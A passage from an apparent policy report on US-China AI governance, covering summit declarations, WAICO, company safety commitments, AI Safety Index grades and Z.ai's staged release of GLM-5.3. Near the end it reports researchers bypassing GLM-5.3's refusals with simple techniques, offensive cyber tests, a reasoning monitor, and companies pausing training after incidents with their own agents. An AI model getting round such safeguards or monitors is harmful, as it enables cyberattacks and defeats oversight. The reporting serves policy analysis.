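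R. David Edelman of MIT, a member of the American team in the Brookings series, accepts that unofficial talks cannot make policy. But he argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. Ryan Hass, who has taken part for seven years, adds that progress is uneven, because meetings can seem to achieve nothing before sudden advances come.

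The Geneva talks fit this defence poorly. About five weeks earlier, Hass and Kahl's Brookings paper, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, offered ideas for the official agenda, drawn from the Tsinghua meetings. The delegations still arrived expecting different conversations, and Hass now calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. The governments either did not use the ideas or found that they did not help with their quarrel over chips.

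The talks have done more to build personal contacts, at least in China. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has signed three of the IDAIS statements and spoken at the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. The scientists met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The organisers list no similar session with senior American officials in their record of the first four meetings.

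Even an official who likes a technical proposal may not be able to do much with it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the ability to evaluate models and authority over national security and diplomacy. Scientists who want both countries to test models for self-replication would therefore have to persuade two offices in each capital, one that understands the test and another that can negotiate about it.

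## Multilateral summits and the United Nations

Since 2023 the United States and China have also discussed AI at international summits and at the United Nations (UN). The first summit was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Britain's decision to invite China was controversial. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Since then they have often disagreed about which texts to sign.

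### What each country signed

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
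| UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) record the Bletchley signatures in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. The other entries still need checking against the official lists of signatories.

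None of these texts is binding, and the ones both countries accepted required little of either. All of them are shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. The two UN resolutions passed without a vote. The United States wrote one on safe AI systems, China wrote one on sharing the technology with poorer countries, and each could support the other's without giving anything up.

The refusals are more informative. In Paris, Vice President Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not join the joint statement. China declined the Seoul document on military AI, but Xi accepted the nuclear principle two months later. The comparison is rough because the Seoul document covered much more, but Beijing seems to care about who is asking and in what setting, as well as about the wording. In A Coruña, Spain, the United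 States and China both declined a text on military AI, nine months before Bessent reported the Shenzhen understanding on the same subject.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, one of which is a scientific panel of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report. It may not prescribe policy and has no power to inspect models or demand companies' records. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against, arguing that the UN was overreaching.

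The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to every UN member. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes its first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a training network. Governments and others had sent more than 1,500 submissions beforehand. Most of the non-governmental groups ranked safety first, but governments prioritised building their own capacity to use AI.

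That ranking matters for anyone who hopes the UN will put pressure on developers. Most member states have no frontier developer to restrain, and they want the United States and China to give them access to AI. If the dialogue follows its members' wishes, participants will press the two countries to share their models more often than to test them.

### China's organisation and Xi's speech

China offers access through its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of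 the World Artificial*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. None of the signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times pointed out in *Waico*.

Five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

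WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' AI systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. The list does not mention testing models or penalising members. WAICO could still become influential through standards. If Chinese engineers write most of a WAICO standard, and a health ministry in Laos buys software that meets it, Chinese products will probably fit the standard best.

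Xi introduced WAICO on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in his first keynote in the event's nine years. He called it an answer to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. He also warned against stretching national security too far, evidently referring to American chip controls. His most concrete promises were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and new cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union.

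In the same speech, Xi called for lasting human control of AI. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, notes that he divided AI's risks into internal and external, which roughly matches the Western distinction between losing control of a system and people misusing it. Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me".

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was less impressed. People close to Chinese regulators told him that in practice "safety" still means security and control of information, and he found that developers gave little priority to the risk of losing control of AI. Xi's speech is therefore a change in what China's leader says, which may matter later if officials use it to justify new rules. The accompanying commitments covered training and access, and none required a Chinese company to test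 or delay a model.

Washington saw WAICO as a rival. In December 2025 it had launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. In June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a related American statement on AI. Reuters then obtained a draft State Department letter to the signatories, and Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* summarises it. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads, and it rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that have conflicting expectations. The draft doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways", according to Business Today's *Can’t have both*. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

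Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it might change the text first, and no one has publicly confirmed that it was sent. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Nothing suggests that the United States considered the invitation.

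The letter would put diplomatic pressure on third countries over their loyalty. Kazakhstan's departure from WAICO, for example, would not change how developers in the United States or China test their models.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's clearest institutional response to the summits. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study and reduce AI risks.

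CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, according to Singer and colleagues. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced it in Paris, although its website does not list her. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's safety institute, and forming a network spared the government from choosing one.

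Singer and colleagues found no sign that, as of June 2025, the association had staff, research teams or a budget of its own. Its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" came before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. They concluded that the association's main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

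Some of its members do test models. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the two bodies under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. CAICT rated two of them high-risk and nine medium-risk, according to AI Safety in China. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. But CAICT was evaluating models well before the association existed, and it published these results as its own work.

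Shanghai AI Laboratory also runs tests, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. It builds its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

The association does well on timing, one of the five questions. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark brought up a Chinese institute, and the association launched eight months later. Nobody had threatened China, but its experts had watched other countries form a group and wanted a body that could take part, much like the diplomats in Johnston's study.

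The match is only partial, because the early institutes both tested models and talked to each other, while China created its association for dialogue. The association cost very little, since China mostly gave existing organisations a common name, whereas Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. But the association was still active in July 2026, when Triolo found it taking part in the Shanghai conference.

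Chinese AI safety research and testing would probably have continued without the summits. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and in July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. But it seems unlikely that China would have set up a body to meet foreign safety institutes if none had existed. The summits can be credited with creating a point of contact, but there is no evidence that they led to any additional tests.

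Singer and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the association's real influence will come through its members, who gained standing at home from the launch in Paris. Two months after the launch, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have influenced this. That is possible, but Yao, Xue and Fu had access to China's leaders long before 2025, so it is difficult to say what the association added.

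### The American institute's new name

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The summit may have influenced the timing, but Biden had issued a broad executive order on AI days earlier, so the US was already setting up government oversight of AI.

Trump revoked that order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is meant to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on voluntary agreements with American developers. It is also meant to evaluate rivals' models and resist foreign rules that the department considers burdensome for American companies. CAISI kept many of the old institute's core functions, according to Singer and colleagues.

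This change followed an American election, and no foreign government had asked for it, so outside pressure does not explain it. The change also hurt the international network of safety institutes. The United States had promised the network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled.

The case is more useful as evidence about the fourth question, whether changes last. Within months, a new president dropped "safety" from the American body's name and ended much of the diplomacy, but the testing survived because American officials had their own reasons to want it. By mid-2025, a count of institutes with "safety" in their names would have left out the American body, which was testing models, and included the Chinese one, which did no testing itself.

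### Friendly forums or a shared vocabulary

One argument against having so many forums is that each government can choose the one that suits it. Washington can work through Pax Silica and ignore the UN panel, while Beijing can sign in Paris, not join the ministers' statement in Seoul, and then found an organisation that includes none of its main critics. A government that faces an awkward demand in one forum can point to its good record in another. The record of signatures largely supports this argument.

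CnAISDA is an exception to Beijing's usual preference for discussing AI governance at the UN, where it can count on many developing countries. Beijing backed CnAISDA even though it was designed to deal with institutes that mostly belong to American allies, which suggests that China does not choose only friendly venues.

Defenders of the summits claim more modestly that repeated meetings give officials common terms, and there is some evidence for this. At its launch, CnAISDA presented a document that called for agreed red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The word "catastrophic" also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The document described the work of safety institutes as evaluation, research and standard-setting, much as the British had described their own institute's work.

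The two countries can still use the same terms for different practices. CAICT observes in its own report that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values. A Chinese official and an American official could both report that a model had passed its safety evaluation, even if the Chinese evaluation checked for politically sensitive answers and the American one checked whether the model would help make a nerve agent.

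The vocabulary is a real gain, but a small one until somebody attaches it to a procedure. Graylin reports unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and describes a proposal for shared test suites and a common way to classify incidents. These would fix the meaning of "safe" more firmly than another declaration, because engineers in both countries would have to run the same tests and compare the results. Graylin thinks WAICO could be one place to work on such standards and favours sending technical experts or observers. He sees China's motives for founding it as competitive, but thinks much of its programme is close to what the UN wants. Sending experts or observers seems a better use of American effort than the draft letter, provided they withdraw if the standards turn out to be about censorship.

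## Company safety promises and public safety scores

Governments have also used the summits to get promises from companies. In Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which gave outsiders something definite to check. Chinese companies made similar promises that December. Several organisations now test developers' models or grade their safety practices, though some do not name the companies that did badly.

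### The Seoul commitments

The companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to the full text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policies, each company promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
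- say how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so

Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* noted that some developers might already have published one.

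A company gives up little by publishing a framework, but it could lose its place in the market by withholding a finished model. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the promise to publish is therefore shallow and the promise to withhold is deep. The text also gives companies a way out of the promise to withhold, because it allows their approach to any of these points to "evolve" if they explain the change in public.

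The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral of France and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025).

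### Who published a framework

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared what eight developers had done on safety by November 2025. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) updated the comparison in July 2026 and added Mistral.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework published by July 2026 | How far the company has carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
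| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Substantially, by its own account |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In progress, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Substantially, by its own account; a reviewer disagreed |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No framework |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Claimed in 2025 to be carrying one out |
| Alibaba | No | No | No framework |
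| DeepSeek | No | No | No framework |

Of the seven companies in the table that signed the Seoul commitments, five have published a safety framework, while neither of the two non-signatories has. But Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, so only Meta and xAI could have published theirs because of the commitments.

Meta published its first framework a week before the Paris summit in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled that year. No law yet required companies to publish one in February, so the Seoul deadline is the most likely reason for the timing. Legislation had more influence on the later revisions, since the leading companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines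 in the United States and the European Union approached.

Z.ai is the best test of whether signing the Seoul commitments mattered in China, because it works under the same regulators as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign. In July 2025 Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a framework and was carrying it out. The institute repeated this claim in November, but its 2026 index says that Z.ai has no published framework. Perhaps Z.ai was counting a document that the institute later decided did not qualify. Either way, two years after Seoul, Z.ai was no further ahead on this point than DeepSeek and Alibaba. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

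Z.ai was more open in other ways. It answered the institute's 2026 survey, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. In 2025 it also said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. But a company willing to sign a foreign pledge is probably also more willing to answer a foreign survey, so signing may not have caused the openness.

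### The Chinese alliance's commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and the ministry's research academy, CAICT, helps run it. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and a ByteDance subsidiary.

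The signatories promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about models' limitations, and study the risks of new uses such as agents. Singer found that some of the wording was identical to that of the Seoul commitments and thinks they directly inspired the Chinese text. If so, within seven months a foreign example had changed what Chinese companies were willing to sign.

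The Chinese text is weaker on the most important decision, which is whether to release a dangerous model. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help with making a nerve agent. Under the Seoul text, the company should hold the model back until it has reduced the risk below its threshold. Under the Chinese text, it should have a procedure for handling the risk but can decide whether that includes delaying the release. The Chinese text also sets no deadline and does not require anyone to publish a framework. However, it includes safety measures for open-source releases, which are particularly relevant to Chinese developers. The Seoul text has no specific promise on these releases.

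CAICT is responsible for most of the checking. In July 2025, CAICT and the safety association CnAISDA launched an expanded version of the commitments, adding promises on international cooperation and the misuse of frontier AI. According to *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), CAICT planned to work with the signatory companies through disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, though this may mean little because CAICT launched the new version with research institutions and the published text lists no companies.

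The Chinese commitments may matter more as a draft of later regulation. Singer points out that the alliance's working groups made proposals in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens here, the companies will change their practices because their own government requires it, though the Seoul summit would still have had some influence on the content of the rules.

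### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers four times since December 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The evidence came mostly from public documents, along with a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

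Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the areas they knew, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, so it would be hard to dismiss the Chinese companies' grades as a purely American judgment.

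| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba | not graded | not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

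Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score in July 2026 was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though the institute's text calls it a C+ in one place. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, so a company's grade could fall because the indicators had changed.

If bad grades put effective pressure on companies, those at the bottom should tend to improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported promising signs among the five lowest-ranked companies. By July 2026, only Meta's grade had improved. Alibaba's had not changed, and the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had dropped. xAI had also stopped answering the survey.

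Meta is the best evidence that the index influences companies, though other pressures could also explain its improvement. Its grade rose from an F to a D+ in 19 months, and by 2026 it was running more internal and external tests of its models. The rise from F to D came after Meta published its framework for the Seoul deadline. The later rise came as legal deadlines approached and after a change in the leadership of its AI work, which reviewers linked to a more serious attitude to risk. Meta is not known to have credited the index. The grades may have helped employees who already wanted more testing to argue for it, but no public evidence shows that they did.

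The institute had less success using its index to get Anthropic to run a human uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. In December 2025 it criticised the company for leaving out such a trial, which is slow and expensive to run. Seven months later, reviewers found that no company had run one for the flagship model under review.

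Publishing a policy is easier. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and by July 2026 Anthropic had also published its own. The institute had asked for this, but so had whistleblower support groups, and California had passed a law protecting AI employees who report dangers.

### Why a better grade may not mean safer conduct

The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure and cannot independently verify what companies report. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more, without changing its safety practices.

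A company with a D, worth 1.0, in all six areas could raise its average without running any more tests. It could publish the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave, and answer the institute's survey. If the reviewers then raised its grade for information sharing to a B, worth 3.0, its average would rise to 1.33, a D+.

That company would still have done something useful, because outsiders can criticise a policy only if they can read it. But some indicators in this area have little to do with how a company handles its models, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also noted the institute's long record of campaigning against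 catastrophic AI risk.

xAI shows how far a company's account of itself can differ from other people's. In July 2025 it told the institute that it had three people working on AI safety and one on product safety. By November it was reporting that it had substantially carried out its framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also found that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about release, so crossing a threshold would not necessarily change anything.

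The grades for risk assessment are a better guide to conduct because they cover tests that companies have carried out. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the three Chinese companies and Mistral each got an F. Even these grades depend on what the companies disclose, so a Chinese developer that reports its tests to a regulator but not to the public could get an F despite having carried them out.

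Other scorecards have the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023, but had to rely on what the companies disclosed.

### Chinese tests, with and without names

Chinese evaluators avoid some of these difficulties by testing the models directly. Of the 15 coding models that CAICT tested in 2025, nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT put only four of the 15 in its two safest categories, but it does not name the model in most of the results, as the translator Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese model released in 2025 produced far more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

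Safety results can put reputational pressure on a developer only if they identify it. CAICT's results show that two of the 15 coding models are high-risk but do not identify them. A hospital choosing a model therefore cannot tell which two to avoid, journalists cannot ask their developers for an explanation, and competitors cannot advertise that they did better.

Guessing which companies made the two high-risk models would be unreliable. It would also be unfair to Alibaba, which would look worse than DeepSeek simply because CAICT tested more of its models. If the two were picked at random from the 15, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one was Alibaba's and a 26 per cent chance that at least one was DeepSeek's.

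Anonymous tests can still change what a company does. If CAICT tells developers their own results, they can fix the problems it found, and officials who know the companies' names can press them in private. Companies may also be more willing to take part if a bad result won't embarrass them. But any change would come from technical feedback or pressure from the Chinese government, and outsiders would struggle to see it.

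CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Companies can advertise a certificate, but if CAICT names only those that pass, customers will not be able to tell a company that failed from one that never entered.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, names the developers in its results. Its monitoring platform covers 15 Chinese and foreign developers and gives their models a risk index for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The index rises as a model's dangerous abilities grow and falls as its safeguards improve. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* described OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models as consistently low-risk, and reported that the indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models had risen early in the year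 under review and then fallen in some areas.

That drop came before Concordia AI published its first results, so its scores cannot have caused it. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of its platform in July, so the two reports may not be directly comparable. No developer is known to have changed a model because of a poor score from Concordia. Because the scores name Chinese models and come from a Chinese organisation, they are a better test of reputational pressure in China than anything CAICT has published.

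### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain one of the strongest promises any developer had made. The company said it would pause developing more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up with their dangers, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic only to consider a pause, and makes this depend on what competitors are doing.

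The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. One of its reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. But OpenAI had acted earlier, giving itself room in April 2025 to relax its requirements in response to competitors.

These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks a company cannot control. That promise makes no exception for competition. The companies can answer that the Seoul text lets them change their approaches if they publicly explain why. If that is enough, a signatory can drop the most demanding of the Seoul promises by publishing a reason.

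There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional on other developers pausing too. If the most careful developer stops alone, the others may take its customers and staff, and the most powerful models will come from companies that take fewer precautions. The tariff model of Downs and colleagues supports this argument, since a large sacrifice is hard to sustain when nobody punishes those who refuse to make it. The institute's reviewers still want companies to commit to pausing even if others do not, because they worry that if every developer waits for the others, none will stop.

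The change did Anthropic little harm, at least in the index. Reviewers criticised it sharply and the institute urged the company to reverse it, but Anthropic kept its overall C+ and its place at the top. Its B- for safety frameworks was the highest grade in that area. It might have scored higher if it had kept the pledge, but a ranking puts little pressure on the leader when its closest competitors have also weakened their promises.

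In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a joint pause, in which well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would stop at the same time on terms each could verify. Their most demanding promise therefore depends on cooperation between Washington and Beijing, and none of the AI agreements Trump and Xi have announced since then mentions a pause. The two companies also did not say what would trigger the joint pause or who would decide when it should end. Both later paused some of their training after incidents involving their own agents.

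## Chinese rules and release decisions in 2026

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that could find software flaws about as well as the best American models. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Chinese developers seldom delay releases like this. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai usually releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai had promised in Seoul not to release models whose risks it could not control, but no Chinese rule is known to have required the delay.

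### A skill that grew faster than planned

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also improved by a surprising amount at using the flaws it found. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training. On ExploitGym, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks under the longer time limit, up from 39 for the previous model, GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so the whole gain came from extra training.

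*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the jump to training in which Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws and the model also learned to exploit them. American models were still ahead at exploitation, which comes later in an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, solved 293 of the same tasks.

### What happened in the two weeks

Z.ai said that selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings first, and that wider access would follow. In practice, it delayed only the release of the weights. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model on the day of the announcement. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代* that the paid programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own products, opened on 19 August.

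| From | Who could use GLM-5.3 | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Security partners and coding subscribers | Request filter, reasoning monitor, the model's own refusals |
| 19 August | Customers of the programming interface | The same |
| 28 August | Anyone who downloaded the weights | The model's own refusals |

The last date comes from IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company noze, gives 25 August instead, perhaps because Z.ai created the download page that day.

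Z.ai has not published what it tested in the interval, though it did name some partners. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and several Chinese security companies, and reports that the work with them uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. But Z.ai released that figure with the original announcement, and 雷峰网's *GLM-5.3 来了* dates the work back to the launch of GLM-5.2 in June, so the count cannot have come from the two-week evaluation. It also measures how well the models find flaws, not how easily a criminal could get GLM-5.3 to help with an attack.

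The stated aim of the interval was to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence, according to 站长之家's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3，自称编程的开源模型*. When the weights came out, Z.ai manager Li Zixuan said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card describes the benchmark methods in detail, including the websites the model could reach during a test, but does not describe the safety evaluation. Outsiders cannot tell what the testers tried, whether anything failed, or whether Z.ai changed the model afterwards.

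The safeguards are better documented. On its own servers, Z.ai uses a small model to filter out obviously malicious requests and a monitor to check GLM-5.3's reasoning for harmful intent. It also trained GLM-5.3 to refuse to help with attacks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only this last safeguard and can try to remove it with further training, which the licence permits.

The licence's one security condition is that a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model as a service. This would apply to a large cloud provider but not to most businesses or criminal groups.

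Tests after the release suggest that the remaining safeguard was weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass it in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the security firm Irregular had a similar result. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

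A safety test can change a release only if the developer is willing to delay it when the model fails. Before the tests were complete, Z.ai announced how long it would wait to publish, and by IT之家's dating it published on schedule. The model's refusals are so easy to get around that it seems more likely Z.ai had already decided to publish, and used the two weeks to do what it could, than that the model passed every test.

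The delay may still have helped defenders a little, since software makers had two more weeks to repair flaws before everyone had the model. Two weeks is short by the field's standards; Google's security researchers, for example, normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

### The smaller model that did not wait

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative, differently. People had been using it under the pseudonym Ox Alpha, and Z.ai released the weights as soon as it revealed what the model was. It used the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times, according to noze.

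Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives no cyber scores for Flash, so it does not show how useful the delay was. If Flash is much worse at hacking than the larger model, the delay was sensible and suggests that Z.ai was responding to a measured danger. If Flash is nearly as good, the delay protected very little, because attackers could use Flash instead, which is also cheaper to run. Either way, Z.ai had not adopted a general practice of withholding weights.

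### Why Z.ai waited

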